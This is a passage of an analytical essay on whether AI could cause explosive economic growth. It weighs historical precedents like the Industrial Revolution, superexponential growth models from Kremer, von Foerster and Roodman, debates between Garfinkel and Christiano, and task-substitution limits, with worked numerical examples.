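Many forecasters also define what they are trying to predict by comparison with past transitions. In 2016 Holden Karnofsky, who then ran Open Philanthropy, defined transformative AI as AI that brings about a transition comparable to, or more significant than, the agricultural or industrial revolution. His colleague Ajeya Cotra quantified this in a 2020 draft report. Growth in gross world product rose from about 0.1 per cent a year before 1700 to about 1 per cent after 1850, so she took a comparable transition to mean a tenfold acceleration. Growth is now 2 to 3 per cent a year, so transformative AI would have to be able to raise it to 20 to 30 per cent.

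Erdil and Besiroglu (2023) also made this comparison in *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*, which examined whether AI could speed up growth by about an order of magnitude, as they say the Industrial Revolution did. On the podcast Hear This Idea (2024), Tamay Besiroglu likewise described explosive growth as roughly ten times the growth rates frontier economies have had.

A definition can't show that such growth is likely, but many people also use the history as an argument. Growth did reach 1 per cent a year, though that would presumably have sounded absurd in 1700, just as 20 per cent sounds absurd to most economists now. Open Philanthropy argued in a report on explosive growth that, because growth has increased so much over history, it would be strange to rule out further increases without understanding what drives growth.

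As an argument against calling explosive growth impossible, this seems right to me-too sceptics and enthusiasts alike, but it gives no probability.

It also leaves open what caused the earlier increase. *Was the industrial revolution a drastic departure from historic trends?* (AI Impacts, 2020) explains that if growth after 1750 broke sharply with the earlier trend, new technologies alone can probably change how fast the whole world economy grows. If growth was already speeding up along a single long curve, the machines of the time explain less of the increase, and one impressive new technology is weaker evidence of another acceleration.

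The earlier speed-up was also slow. By The Economist's figures, world growth rose from 0.1 per cent a year before 1700 to 0.5 per cent between 1700 and 1820, and reached 1.9 per cent only by the end of the nineteenth century. This makes it a poor precedent for a similar rise within a decade.

### Clancy's reply

In *Is the Industrial Revolution a good precedent for explosive economic growth today?* (July 2026), the economist Matt Clancy argued that the comparison is misleading. He had already debated explosive growth with Besiroglu in *The Great Inflection?*. Clancy accepts that growth sped up enormously. In his figures, UK income per person grew by about 0.07 per cent a year from 1252 to 1652 and by about 1.02 per cent a year from 1850 to 1913, about fifteen times as fast.

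He objects that single years of such growth were already common, since ten times the old average is only 0.7 per cent, which a decent harvest could produce. Today, a year of growth at ten times the world's long-run average is much rarer. Someone told in 1700 that the economy would one day grow by 1 per cent a year would already have seen many such years, but nobody in a rich country has seen anything like 20 per cent as a normal rate.

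To compare the two periods, Clancy measures the acceleration against the standard deviation of yearly growth, a measure of how much growth typically varies from year to year. The calculation has this form:

equivalent growth today = today's growth + (rise in growth then / standard deviation then) × standard deviation today

He finds that an acceleration like the Industrial Revolution's would take frontier economies to about 2.8 per cent a year.

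To illustrate with invented but plausible numbers, suppose the standard deviation was 3 percentage points in pre-industrial England and is 2.5 points in rich countries today, which grow by 2 per cent a year.

1. British growth rose by 1.02 − 0.07 = 0.95 points, or 0.32 standard deviations.
2. Today, 0.32 standard deviations is 0.8 points, which gives growth of 2.8 per cent.
3. If yearly growth follows a bell curve, pre-industrial England had growth above 0.7 per cent in about two years out of five.
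4. Growth of 20 per cent today would be more than seven standard deviations above average, so it would essentially never happen by chance.

Clancy's point that tenfold years were common weakens the argument from incredulity but doesn't remove it, because sustained growth made the Industrial Revolution a turning point. Even people in 1700 who were used to single years of growth at that rate would have been surprised by a century of it, since bad years had always cancelled out the good ones.

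The standard deviation is also an odd way to measure a change in long-run growth. If English harvests had been half as variable, with the same average growth before and after, people in 1913 would have been just as rich, but the Industrial Revolution would count as twice as large. Errors in the medieval estimates make growth look more variable than it was, which makes the acceleration look smaller.

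These problems change the result only slightly. If the true standard deviation in pre-industrial England was 2.1 points instead of 3, today's equivalent rises from 2.8 to about 3.1 per cent. To get 20 per cent, growth would have to vary about nineteen times as much today as it did then. Any reasonable choice of standard deviations therefore gives a modest figure, so Clancy's result follows mostly from his decision to compare increases in percentage points instead of ratios.

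That decision has some merit. After a century, growth of 1.02 per cent leaves people 2.6 times as rich as they would have been at 0.07 per cent, and growth of 2.8 per cent leaves them 2.2 times as rich as they would have been at 2 per cent. By this measure, the two accelerations are of similar size, while an acceleration to 20 per cent would be far larger. A century of growth at 1.02 per cent makes people about 2.8 times as rich as they were at the start, a gain that growth of 20 per cent would bring in about five and a half years.

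Even some sceptics of explosive growth expect a change larger than the Industrial Revolution on Clancy's scale. In *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, Moll and Imas (2026) consider growth above 10 per cent extremely unlikely in the next 10 to 15 years but think 4 to 5 per cent is a reasonable baseline.

### Ratios or percentage points?

Ratios between growth rates are unstable here because pre-industrial growth was so close to zero. The estimates below are all for growth in income per person. Halperin's *Macrohistory in Six Facts* gives the lowest starting figure, 0.01 per cent, with growth reaching 1 per cent around 1870. The last two columns apply each change to today's growth, taken as 2 per cent.

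| Estimate | Growth before | Growth after | Same ratio today | Same rise in points today |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Broadberry | 0.13% | 0.48% | 7% | 2.4% |
| Clancy | 0.07% | 1.02% | 29% | 3.0% |
| Crafts and Mills | 0.03% | 1.03% | 69% | 3.0% |
| Halperin | 0.01% | 1% | 200% | 3.0% |

Nobody could detect the difference between growth of 0.01 and 0.07 per cent within a lifetime, and medieval records are hardly good enough to show which rate is right. But if growth rose today by the same ratio as in the Industrial Revolution, the lower rate would imply growth of 200 per cent and the higher rate 29 per cent. The rise in percentage points depends much less on which early rate is used.

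A stable measure can still predict badly, so we can test both the percentage-point rise and the ratio against the only earlier case, using Hanson's estimates for total output. Farming raised growth from about 0.0003 to 0.08 per cent a year. A forecaster in the farming era would have predicted growth of about 0.15 per cent under industry by expecting the same percentage-point rise again, or about 20 per cent by expecting the same ratio. Actual growth has been around 3 per cent, so the percentage-point forecast was too low by a factor of about 20, and the ratio forecast was too high by a factor of about seven.

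One case can't establish a rule, and this one depends on very rough figures for hunting societies. It still suggests that neither calculation deserves much confidence as a forecast. The size of the next acceleration depends on what would limit production once AI systems did most mental work, and economic models of AI address that directly.

### Choosing turning points in hindsight

All these calculations start from transitions that people picked out because faster growth followed. Hanson acknowledges that his model treats only a handful of the thousands of large changes in economic history as fundamental. In an addendum to his essay, Garfinkel considers it plausible that the Industrial Revolution was a distinct "phase transition" of this kind, but such transitions are much easier to recognise afterwards than at the start.

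A fairer reference class would include episodes that looked promising and then faded. The episodes already discussed are Song China's coke-smelted iron, Holland's boom after 1540, England's new draperies after 1650, British machinery after 1760, and American computers after 1960. Of these five, only British machinery has so far led to a lasting acceleration. The one-in-five rate is crude because the list is short and omits unrecorded booms. Luck may also explain much of a single success, as Crafts argued about England and France.

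Halperin asks whether to start from 150 years of steady 2 per cent growth at the economic frontier or from the much longer history in which growth sped up. Asterisk's *Why can't technologists and economists agree on AI?* (2026) suggests that the two groups may differ more in starting beliefs like these than in what they think about AI.

Selection affects estimates of size too. Hanson's speed-ups of over a hundredfold and Cotra's of tenfold describe transitions that succeeded, so they apply only if another one happens. Suppose a forecaster gives AI a one in five chance of raising growth to 20 per cent and otherwise expects it to stay at 2 per cent. The probability-weighted average is 5.6 per cent, but the most likely result is no acceleration.

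## Has growth been speeding up all along, and where would that lead?

Counting transitions assumes that they were separate events, but some economists think there was only one long acceleration. They think the growth rate has risen with the size of the world economy since prehistory, and that farming and industry are both part of the same curve. If they are right, growth should keep speeding up without any new kind of economy, and the mathematics leads to infinite output within decades. The mechanism behind this view is plausible, but the historical evidence for it is much weaker than the usual charts suggest.

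### More people, more ideas

The mechanism is a loop in which more people have more ideas, better ideas raise output, and more output feeds more people. It depends on the fact that any number of people can use the same idea at once. A better way to plough can help every farmer who hears of it, while an ox can work for only one farmer at a time.

Michael Kremer, whose population figures De Long used, modeled the loop in his 1993 paper *Population Growth and Technological Change* and compared the model with population estimates going back a million years. He assumed that income stays at a Malthusian level and that productivity grows faster when there are more people to have ideas. In the valley from the first section, a worker's wage is proportional to productivity divided by the square root of the number of workers.

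1. Suppose 100 workers raise productivity by 0.1 per cent a year. Population can then grow by 0.2 per cent a year without lowering the wage.
2. When the population reaches 200, twice as many people are having ideas, so productivity grows by 0.2 per cent a year and population by 0.4 per cent.
3. At 400 people, population grows by 0.8 per cent.

Nobody in the valley gets richer, but the growth rate doubles each time the population doubles. A Malthusian economy can therefore look stagnant to the people living in it while its total output grows faster and faster.

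Kremer also found something close to a natural experiment. Rising seas at the end of the last Ice Age separated several groups of people for about ten thousand years. From largest to smallest, their territories were the Old World (Europe, Asia and Africa), the Americas, Australia, Tasmania and Flinders Island, a small island north-east of Tasmania. If larger populations produce more ideas, the larger territories should have had more advanced technology when Europeans reached the others after 1500. The Old World did have the most advanced technology and the densest population, followed by the Americas and then Australia. Tasmania had very simple technology, and the people of Flinders Island had died out thousands of years before.

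The ranking fits the theory well, but it contains only five cases, and population wasn't the only difference between them. The Old World also had more plants and animals worth domesticating. The theory also doesn't explain why growth took off in Britain rather than China, which had many times as many people. It explains growth in the whole world, where ideas eventually spread, better than growth in any one country.

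### Why the curve reaches infinity

A single formula covers this kind of growth:

growth rate = s × (output)^B

Here s is a constant, and B measures how strongly the growth rate responds to output. If B is 0, the growth rate is constant and growth is exponential. If B is 1, as in the valley, the growth rate doubles whenever output does. If B is anything above 0, growth is superexponential and output reaches infinity at a finite date, determined by B and the current growth rate, g.

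1. If output grows at rate g, then (output)^B grows at rate B × g. The growth rate is proportional to (output)^B, so it also grows at rate B × g.
2. In a short time, g therefore rises by B × g² per year.
3. When g rises by some small amount, 1/g falls by that amount divided by g². So 1/g falls by exactly B each year, however large g already is.
4. Since 1/g falls at a steady pace, it reaches zero after (1/g) / B years, and growth is then infinite.

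time left = 1 / (B × g)

In the model, an economy growing at 2 per cent a year reaches infinite output in 1 / 0.02 = 50 years if B = 1, and in 100 years if B = 0.5.

### Doomsday on a Friday

In *Doomsday* (1960), von Foerster, Mora and Amiot applied this formula to world population, three decades before Kremer. Biologists usually assumed that crowding slows population growth, as it does for fruit flies in a milk bottle. Von Foerster and colleagues argued that humans might be different, because communication lets people cooperate against nature, and larger groups may do this better.

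They searched the literature for estimates of world population between the time of Christ and 1958, found 24, and discarded any that seemed to be copied from another. The best-fitting curve was

population = 179 billion / (years left until 2026.87)^0.99

The date 2026.87 is Friday 13 November 2026, with a margin of error of five and a half years. The estimates typically differed from the curve by only about 7 per cent. By their calculation, Charlemagne could have used the same method to predict the date to within 300 years, and Napoleon to within 30.

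They were partly joking. They wrote that our great-great-grandchildren would not starve but would "be squeezed to death", and Time magazine reported that von Foerster did not really believe in an infinite population. Their serious purpose was to argue for birth control, and they wanted a "peoplo-stat" that would hold the average family to slightly more than two children.

The table compares their formula with the population figures that Roodman uses, in billions.

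| Year | Formula | Actual |
|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 2.8 | 3.0 |
| 1980 | 4.0 | 4.4 |
| 1990 | 5.0 | 5.3 |
| 2000 | 6.9 | 6.1 |
| 2010 | 10.9 | 6.9 |
| 2019 | 23.2 | 7.6 |

For about thirty years the forecast was, if anything, too low. Stuart Umpleby published a note in *Science* in 1987 titled "World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule", and Willms, in *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?*, found that the population was still ahead in 1994. As of early October 2026, the forecast date is still five weeks away, but the actual population fell behind the forecast about a quarter of a century ago. At the start of 2026, the formula gave about 205 billion people, while the world had a little over 8 billion.

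It failed because people began to have fewer children as they got richer. Women worldwide had an average of 4.97 children in the early 1950s and 2.47 in 2015–20, not far from what von Foerster and colleagues wanted their peoplo-stat to achieve. According to Open Philanthropy, better ways to grow wheat or raise sheep used to lead to more people, but in the last century they have mostly raised living standards. This broke the last link in Kremer's loop, from more output to more people.

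The curve would have failed before 2026 anyway. By 2019 it implied population growth of more than 12 per cent a year, which is biologically impossible. Even if the world's population had grown at 4 per cent a year, faster than almost any country has managed for long, it would have fallen behind the curve soon after 2000.

A failed date also doesn't rule out the formula, because a forecaster can change the constants to move the date. This makes the forecast hard to prove wrong. *End of the world in 2026?* points out that a curve that reaches infinity around 2100 also fits the population data reasonably well.

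### Roodman adds chance

The loop could in principle continue despite the fall in fertility if extra output now pays for more research and education instead of more people. This is one reason to fit the curve to output rather than population, as Roodman did in 2020.

He built his series by multiplying population by income per person. The population figures before 1500 come mostly from McEvedy and Jones's atlas. Income per person starts at 400 dollars in 10,000 BC and joins Maddison's estimates in AD 1, and he filled the gaps by assuming that income rose with population. In the resulting series, gross world product rises from 1.6 billion dollars in 10,000 BC to 73.6 trillion in 2019, in 1990 prices. He didn't use De Long's extra factor for new kinds of goods, because products also improved before 1800 and nobody knows by how much.

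Most earlier researchers drew a smooth curve and treated any distance from it as an error. Roodman objected that real shocks have lasting effects. If a plague kills a third of the population, there are fewer people to have ideas for generations afterwards, and the whole later path shifts. His equation therefore includes chance at every moment:

change in output = s × (output)^(1+B) + δ × output + random shock

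The first term is the superexponential formula multiplied by output. The second, with δ slightly below zero, allows for lost knowledge and equipment. The typical size of the shocks depends on the size of the economy. Running this equation thousands of times from 10,000 BC produces thousands of histories. People invent the wheel a thousand years early in one history and never invent it in another. Roodman looked for the constants that make the actual history most likely.

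His results depend on how far back the data go and on whether he used every year after 1950 or one year per decade.

| Data | B | Median date of infinite output |
|---|---|---|
| From 10,000 BC, one year per decade | 0.55 | 2047 |
| From 10,000 BC, every year | 0.43 | 2073 |
| From 1 million BC, one year per decade | 0.63 | 2041 |
| From 1 million BC, every year | 0.52 | 2060 |

He mildly prefers the first version. Language probably changed how people shared ideas some 40,000 to 50,000 years ago, so growth before then may have followed different rules. Yearly figures may also mix short-term ups and downs into the long-run pattern. The 2047 date has a standard error of eight years. The same method applied to population alone gives 2175.

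In the preferred version of the equation, the chance that output never becomes infinite is less than one in 10^69. That figure assumes the equation is exactly right and accounts only for random shocks. The equation also predicts dates poorly over long periods. With the same constants, starting from the economy of 10,000 BC, the median date of infinite output is AD 1527.

### Why an economist would take infinity seriously

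Roodman doesn't expect infinite output either. He took the result seriously because, in his view, steady growth is harder to explain than accelerating growth.

The standard growth model, which Robert Solow and Trevor Swan developed in the 1950s, produces steady growth because economists assume that population and technology grow at constant rates, for reasons outside the model. This assumption makes little sense over thousands of years, since a richer world can support more people and more inventors. Roodman let output feed back into technology, equipment, population and education. Such an economy almost never settles at a constant positive growth rate. In one pair of simulations, he gave two economies the same population but set their other inputs at 0.03117 in one and 0.03107 in the other. The first barely changed for thousands of years and then grew explosively around 1800, while the second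 decayed.

In Roodman's model, growth can be explosive even as ideas get harder to find, because more equipment, people and education can make up for the growing difficulty of research. Nicholas Bloom and colleagues found that American research has become much less productive, with ever more researchers needed to keep progress going. Roodman's parameter for this effect is zero if past discoveries neither help nor hinder new ones and negative if they make new ones harder. He recalculated Bloom's figures for the United States from 1930 to 2015 and got about −3, while his example economy remains explosive at any value above −9.

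This is a good answer as long as all those inputs respond to output. Population no longer responds in the way Malthus described, and Roodman's simple equation can't represent that change because it has only one variable.

He also tried adding a natural resource that renews slowly and that production uses up. Output began to explode as before, but then the resource ran out and output collapsed to zero. Roodman concluded that the infinity is best read as a warning that the world economy may be less stable than the last two centuries suggest. He thought AI was the most plausible cause of a large rise in output, but also listed ways output could collapse.

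### The world was already below the curve

With B = 0.55 and growth of 3 per cent a year, the time left is 1 / (0.55 × 0.03), or about 61 years. Roodman's median date of 2047 was 28 years after his last data point, in 2019. A gap of 28 years would require growth in 2019 of 1 / (0.55 × 28), or about 6.5 per cent a year, but world output had grown by 3.6 per cent a year since 2010.

The date comes out so early because the equation calculates the current growth rate from the size of the economy rather than from recent growth. The next table uses Roodman's constants and output figures to compare the equation's growth rates with actual growth, in per cent a year. The middle column shows the equation's rate for the size of the economy at the start of each period, leaving out random shocks.

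| Period | Growth by the formula | Actual growth |
|---|---|---|
| AD 1–1000 | 0.16 | 0.04 |
| 1000–1500 | 0.20 | 0.17 |
| 1500–1700 | 0.32 | 0.19 |
| 1700–1820 | 0.40 | 0.52 |
| 1820–70 | 0.56 | 0.84 |
| 1870–1913 | 0.71 | 2.1 |
| 1913–50 | 1.2 | 1.8 |
| 1950–70 | 1.7 | 4.9 |
| 1970–90 | 2.8 | 3.5 |
| 1990–2010 | 4.1 | 3.5 |
| 2010–19 | 6.0 | 3.6 |

Actual growth was below the formula for most of two thousand years, then above it for nearly three centuries, and has been below it again since about 1990. Independent random shocks shouldn't produce such long runs above or below the formula. Roodman noticed this too, and in a formal test he found that his errors were related to one another, which his equation doesn't allow. Output in 1820, 1870 and 1913 was increasingly high relative to what the equation predicted from the previous figure, and since 1960 each new figure has been lower relative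 to its prediction than the one before. Both patterns get stronger when he predicts each figure using only earlier data.

Growth was faster than the long-run curve implies during the industrial era, but has been slower in recent decades. World output grew more than fivefold between 1970 and 2019. With B = 0.55, that should have raised the growth rate to about two and a half times its 1970 level, but the rate didn't rise at all.

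These misses, by a factor of two or three, are hard to see on an ordinary logarithmic chart because output has grown about 46,000-fold since 10,000 BC. The curve therefore looks impressive over ten thousand years even though it is of little use over a period of thirty.

### How good is the evidence before 1500?

In *Does economic history point toward a singularity*, Garfinkel found very little evidence that growth was already accelerating before the Industrial Revolution. Kremer's population estimates for 10,000 BC to 400 BC, for example, seem to come from a single speculative paragraph in a much older book.

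Everyone agrees that growth sped up between about 1500 and 1900. Garfinkel asked whether this continued an old trend or was a single change from slow to fast growth. Roodman's main statistical test doesn't answer this, since it compares superexponential growth with a constant growth rate for all of history, which hardly anyone believes in.

The case for an older trend depends largely on the estimate of world population in AD 1. In Roodman's data, the population was 4 million in 10,000 BC, 168 million in AD 1 and 438 million in 1500. It therefore grew by an average of 0.037 per cent a year before AD 1 and 0.064 per cent afterwards, which looks like acceleration. But if the true figure for AD 1 was 252 million, or 50 per cent higher, growth was 0.041 per cent a year before and 0.037 per cent afterwards, so there was no acceleration. An error of that size is well within the HYDE database's margin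 for that year.

Roodman checked whether errors of this size matter. He scaled all the early figures down, adjusting the more uncertain ones by more, and the median date moved only to 2050. Scaling them up instead moved it only to 2043. But each test shifts all the ancient figures in the same direction, so neither shows what happens if the AD 1 figure is wrong and its neighbours are right.

Garfinkel also fitted an equation like Kremer's to the population data up to 1700 only. The plausible range for the exponent ran from about −0.2 to 0.5, so the data were compatible with anything from no acceleration to nearly as much as Roodman found. His reading on farming led him to think that new ideas contributed less to growth before 1700 than Kremer's model implies, because people also produced more by clearing land and spreading existing crops and animals to new places.

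### The replies

Roodman's first main point in the discussion under the essay was that Garfinkel had defined his target too narrowly. Garfinkel tested whether growth rises in proportion to output (B = 1), while Roodman's estimate of B was 0.55. Any B above zero still leads to infinity, so evidence against B = 1 doesn't rule that out. Roodman is right, although Garfinkel's range for B also includes zero.

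Roodman's second point was that a history of separate growth phases doesn't imply a calmer future. He accepted that growth may well have sped up in episodes, and that those episodes could all be over. But in Hanson's model, the best-known of this kind, the next growth mode doubles output within weeks. If new modes kept arriving at that pace, output would look much as if it were going to infinity.

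Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, wrote the longest reply. He agreed that the figures for AD 1 to 1500 are too unreliable to use, but he thought that discarding them left people with whatever they had believed before. He gave two reasons for believing that growth had accelerated continuously.

- A model with three separate growth rates has more numbers to adjust than Roodman's, so it ought to fit better and deserves less credit when it does.
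- Growth sped up over several centuries after 1500, the one period with decent data. Three fixed rates with sudden jumps between them describe this badly.

Christiano suspected that people believe in separate revolutions mainly because historians have always told the story that way. He made a partial exception for farming. If total food is farmed food plus foraged food, and only the farmed part is increasing, the growth rate of the total can change quite suddenly once people farm more food than they forage.

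Garfinkel answered that a change from one kind of economy to another could easily take a few hundred years, so the gradual speed-up after 1500 fits both views. Potatoes and maize from the Americas also gave the Old World's population a one-time boost during those centuries. His strongest reason for favouring separate phases was that farming and industrial societies differ in so many ways, including energy sources, transport speed and the role of science.

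Garfinkel seems right about the ancient data, and Christiano seems right that bad data can't favour separate phases over a continuous curve. Their practical conclusions were also closer than their long argument suggests. Christiano said the history persuaded him only that a future acceleration was possible, which is a much weaker claim than a forecast with a median date of 2047. He said he then looked at what was happening in technology.

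Holden Karnofsky had used the loop of people and ideas in a series of essays arguing that this century may be the most important in history. In *A note on historical economic growth*, a post on his blog Cold Takes, he acknowledged this debate and called the past data "a reasonable (though ambiguous) fit" with accelerating growth, adding that he was far from confident. The loop doesn't depend on how many people lived in AD 1, so someone can give up the long-run curve and still think that growth would accelerate if output could again be turned into more minds.

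### Does productivity grow by constant amounts?

Thomas Philippon reached nearly the opposite conclusion from modern data. He argued in 2022 that productivity doesn't grow by a steady percentage, let alone a rising one, but by about the same amount every year. Jones, López-Salido and Philippon (2026), in *Is Growth Additive?*, tested this more formally. (This is Callum Jones of the Federal Reserve Board, not the Charles Jones who modelled the Industrial Revolution.)

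Suppose American productivity was 1 in 1947. On this account, it has risen by roughly 0.025 every year since. At first that is growth of 2.5 per cent. After 40 years productivity has doubled to 2, so the same 0.025 is only 1.25 per cent, and after 60 years it is 1 per cent. The slowdown economists have tried to explain since the 1970s would then be just the result of expressing constant additions as percentages.

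They fitted both growth models to data for 1947–83 and used them to predict productivity for 1984–2019. The constant-addition line stayed close to actual productivity, while the exponential curve rose far above it. Using data from 1890 to 2022, they also gave each model a starting probability and updated it according to how well the model predicted productivity ten years ahead. The probability of the constant-addition model approached one, even when it started low. In most of the 23 countries they studied, the constant-addition model again did better, and the exponential model's ten-year forecast errors were 30 to 60 per cent larger.

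Constant additions fit the same formula as before, but with B equal to −1, since the percentage growth rate halves whenever productivity doubles.

The yearly addition to productivity can change over the long run. In the American data it more than tripled after about 1930, as factories and households adopted electricity and other new technologies, and neither model could have predicted that. Philippon's earlier work found similar breaks in Britain near 1650 and 1830. Productivity may therefore grow in straight lines that occasionally become steeper, which is closer to Garfinkel's separate phases than to Roodman's curve.

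The statistical result is also less decisive than its probability near one makes it look, because the test compares only two models. Jones and colleagues acknowledge that neither is likely to be exactly true, and that they couldn't reject a curve that bends upwards more gently than an exponential. But they do have strong evidence that, apart from the one break, productivity in rich countries hasn't accelerated by itself over the past ninety years.

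### What each shape would mean for this century

For all three values of B, the table assumes that world output grows by 3 per cent in 2026 and then follows the corresponding shape exactly.

| Shape | Growth in 2050 | Output in 2050 (2026 = 1) | Output in 2100 (2026 = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant additions (B = −1) | 1.7% | 1.7 | 3.2 |
| Constant percentage (B = 0) | 3% | 2.0 | 8.9 |
| Superexponential (B = 0.55) | 5% | 2.5 | Infinite by 2087 |

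The first row is only an illustration, because Jones and colleagues studied productivity, not total output. If American productivity keeps rising by 0.025 a year, on a scale where its 1947 level is 1, it will be about 60 per cent higher in 2100 than in 2026. Firms would also add equipment as productivity rose, so output per worker would roughly double.

The superexponential date is very sensitive to B. Kremer's estimates from population data were 1 or slightly more, and AI Impacts found that growth rates in De Long's series rose roughly in proportion to the size of the economy, which also suggests a value near 1. With B = 1 and growth of 3 per cent, the date is 33 years away instead of 61.

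If growth has come in separate phases, there is no curve to put in the table. Growth would stay near its present rate, or drift down, until something started a new phase, and we can't tell from the history of output when that will be.

Telling these shapes apart by watching world output would take a long time. On the superexponential path, growth would reach only about 3.5 per cent in 2035, a difference of half a point, and average growth has varied by more than that between recent decades. By 2050 the difference would be obvious. The explosive phase would come late and quickly, with growth passing 20 per cent around 2077, ten years before the path reaches infinity.

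That path also requires extra output to keep producing extra ideas. Before the 1960s, this happened in large part through population growth. World population growth has since slowed to about 1 per cent a year, and Roodman notes that it falls to 0.7 per cent by 2100 even in the United Nations' high projection. Without a substitute for population growth, such as AI systems that do research, the history of the loop is a reason to expect slower economic growth.

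## Could AI remove today's limit on growth as coal removed the limit of land?

Land limited Britain's output until coal made it less important. Labour limits output in rich economies today in a similar way. A firm can get more machines within months, but a new worker takes about twenty years to raise and educate. If AI systems could do what workers do, and firms could build them like other machines, labour might become less important, as land did.

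This argument relies on how production works now, which economists can at least partly measure, whereas Hanson's growth modes and Roodman's curve rely on guesses about ancient populations.

### How much does labour limit output?

One way to measure how much an input limits growth is to estimate how much output would rise if all the other inputs doubled. Bouscasse and colleagues' estimates of land's importance imply that doubling England's workers and capital on the same land would have raised output by 38 per cent before the Industrial Revolution and by 64 per cent in 1860.

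The same calculation works for labour if its share of income reflects its importance in production. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, put that share at 58 per cent in American private business in 2023. Doubling all machines and buildings with the same workers would therefore raise output by only about 34 per cent.

Labour's share has fallen since 2000, when it was 67 per cent, but nearly all of the fall came before AI systems could do much office work, and the share has fallen little so far in the 2020s. The earlier fall brought no lasting acceleration in growth. Labour may also be harder to replace than farmland, because people do many different kinds of work.

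For the analogy to hold, AI would have to reduce the need for workers across the whole economy, including the industries that supply AI itself. A large gain in productivity isn't enough. Farming let people produce far more food than hunting did, but land still limited growth.

Suppose an AI company earns $100. It pays $30 to its staff, keeps $10 as profit and spends $60 on computing. The data centre's owner pays $15 of that in wages, keeps $15 and spends $30 on chips. The chip maker pays $12 in wages and keeps the rest. The AI company seems to need little labour, but workers across the three companies receive $57 of the $100, almost the same share as in American business generally. The dollar figures are invented, and nobody seems to have thoroughly estimated the real ones.

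### An economy that runs on capital alone

In the simplest model of full automation, machines do every task, so output is proportional to capital. Each year people invest part of their output in new capital, and some of the old capital wears out:

growth = saving rate × (output / capital) − depreciation rate

In an ordinary economy, extra machines become less useful as firms run out of people to operate them. Here the machines need no operators, so the millionth machine adds as much as the first, and growth can continue forever without new inventions.

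It need not be fast, though. Suppose people save 25 per cent of output and 5 per cent of capital wears out each year.

- If capital is worth three times yearly output, roughly as it is now, growth is 25/3 − 5 = 3.3 per cent a year.
- If capital is worth the same as yearly output, growth is 25 − 5 = 20 per cent.
- To reach 30 per cent, each dollar of capital must produce $1.40 of output a year.

In the first case, machines have taken every job and the economy grows about as fast as the world economy does today. That growth rate depends on how much a dollar of AI capital can produce, which better technology would raise over time. If output per dollar of capital started at the level in the first case and rose by 2 per cent a year, growth would begin at 5.3 per cent and reach nearly 14 per cent after 35 years.

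Erdil and Besiroglu tried to estimate what an AI worker would cost. They took a best guess that the human brain performs about 10^15 calculations a second, and found that computer hardware of that speed cost around $15,000 in 2023. Their model also includes ordinary capital, such as buildings, and has growth above 30 per cent a year if

cost of an AI worker ≤ $150,000 × (saving rate)^(10/7)

If an AI worker costs $15,000, a saving rate of 20 per cent is enough, and many Western countries have saved that much. But if the brain performs ten times as many calculations as assumed, which is within the range of published estimates, an AI worker costs $150,000 and people would have to save their entire income. Hardware prices have been halving about every two and a half years, and at that rate the cost would fall back to about $15,000 in eight years.

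The estimate leaves out robot bodies, depreciation, and the higher chip prices that a rush to build AI workers would cause. If equipment wore out at 30 per cent a year, the necessary saving rate would double to 40 per cent. Above all, the estimate assumes that software already exists that uses hardware as efficiently as the brain does. It therefore estimates what would follow from human-level AI, and gives no reason to expect such AI by a particular date.

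### When output pays for research

In Kremer's model, more people produce more ideas, and those ideas raise output, which supports more people. This loop weakened as families had fewer children. AI could restore it if people could spend extra output on AI systems that do research.

Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones developed an influential model of this in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (2019). They treated AI as the latest form of automation, in which machines take over tasks in both production and research. Growth can become explosive if machines take over all of these tasks, but a few that they cannot do may be enough to hold it back.

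Davidson examined the same possibility in another 2021 report and also thought that AI could restart the loop. He tentatively estimated that if somebody develops sufficiently advanced AI, there is a 30 per cent chance that growth will exceed 30 per cent a year this century.

Erdil and Besiroglu give a simple condition for acceleration:

return to research + return to capital > 1

Both returns are exponents. The return to research is about 0.32, derived from Bloom and colleagues' figures for the United States. Doubling research effort therefore eventually multiplies productivity by 2^0.32, an increase of about 25 per cent.

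1. With capital's present share of income, the return to capital is 0.42 and the sum is 0.74. Doubling both capital and research raises output by 67 per cent. Since output has not doubled, it can't pay for another doubling of both as easily, and growth fades unless the population grows.
2. If capital can do everything, its return is 1 and the sum is 1.32. Doubling both multiplies output by 2.5, so the next doubling is easier to pay for and growth accelerates.

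Growth would start to accelerate well before full automation, once labour, land and anything else that people can't multiply account for less than 32 per cent of production. Labour alone now accounts for 58 per cent.

The two researchers put the chance of widespread automation followed by explosive growth this century at about even. They warn against confidence in that figure, partly because it relies on economic models far outside the conditions in which anyone has tested them. Their caution seems right, particularly for the 0.32, which describes research still done by people.

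### The slowest tasks set the pace

The main objection is that production needs many different tasks, and a large supply of one can't make up for a shortage of another. Economists call the scarce tasks "weak links". *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (Jones, 2026) gives the example of computers that invert matrices very quickly, while people must still decide which matrix to invert.

Whether scarce tasks limit output depends on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily producers can use more of one task to make up for less of another. Producers can do without some tasks entirely if the elasticity is above 1, but every task is essential if it is below 1.

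Suppose tasks fall into two equal halves, with an elasticity of one half. If *a* and *b* are the amounts of work done in each half, output is

output = 1 / (0.5/a + 0.5/b)

At the start, both amounts are 1 and so is output. AI then makes the first half cheaper and cheaper.

- With twice as much work done in the first half, output is 1.33.
- With ten times as much, it is 1.82.
- With a hundred times as much, it is 1.98.
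- With an unlimited amount, it is 2.

Making half of all tasks free therefore only doubles output. Similarly, if a journey takes half an hour on foot and half an hour by train, even an instant train would only halve the total time.

Jones and Tonetti derive a general formula for the gain. The table applies it to several groups of tasks, each measured by its present share of spending, and shows how many times larger output would be if that group's tasks were free and nothing else changed.

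| Tasks that become free | Elasticity 0.3 | Elasticity 0.5 | Elasticity 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software, 2% of GDP | 1.01 | 1.02 | 1.06 |
| Cognitive work, a third of GDP | 1.19 | 1.5 | 3.4 |
| Half of all tasks | 1.35 | 2 | 8 |
| 95% of all tasks | 3.6 | 20 | 8,000 |

Most studies of how easily machines can replace workers find an elasticity between about 0.3 and 0.7. Jones and Tonetti argue that the elasticity between tasks must be lower still, and they prefer a value of 0.3. Spending on computers also suggests a low elasticity. A chip now has about 50 million times as many transistors as in the 1970s, yet the share of American business income that goes to computers fell from 4.3 per cent around 2000 to 3.0 per cent recently. If computing could easily replace other inputs, firms would have spent a growing share of their money on it as it became cheaper.

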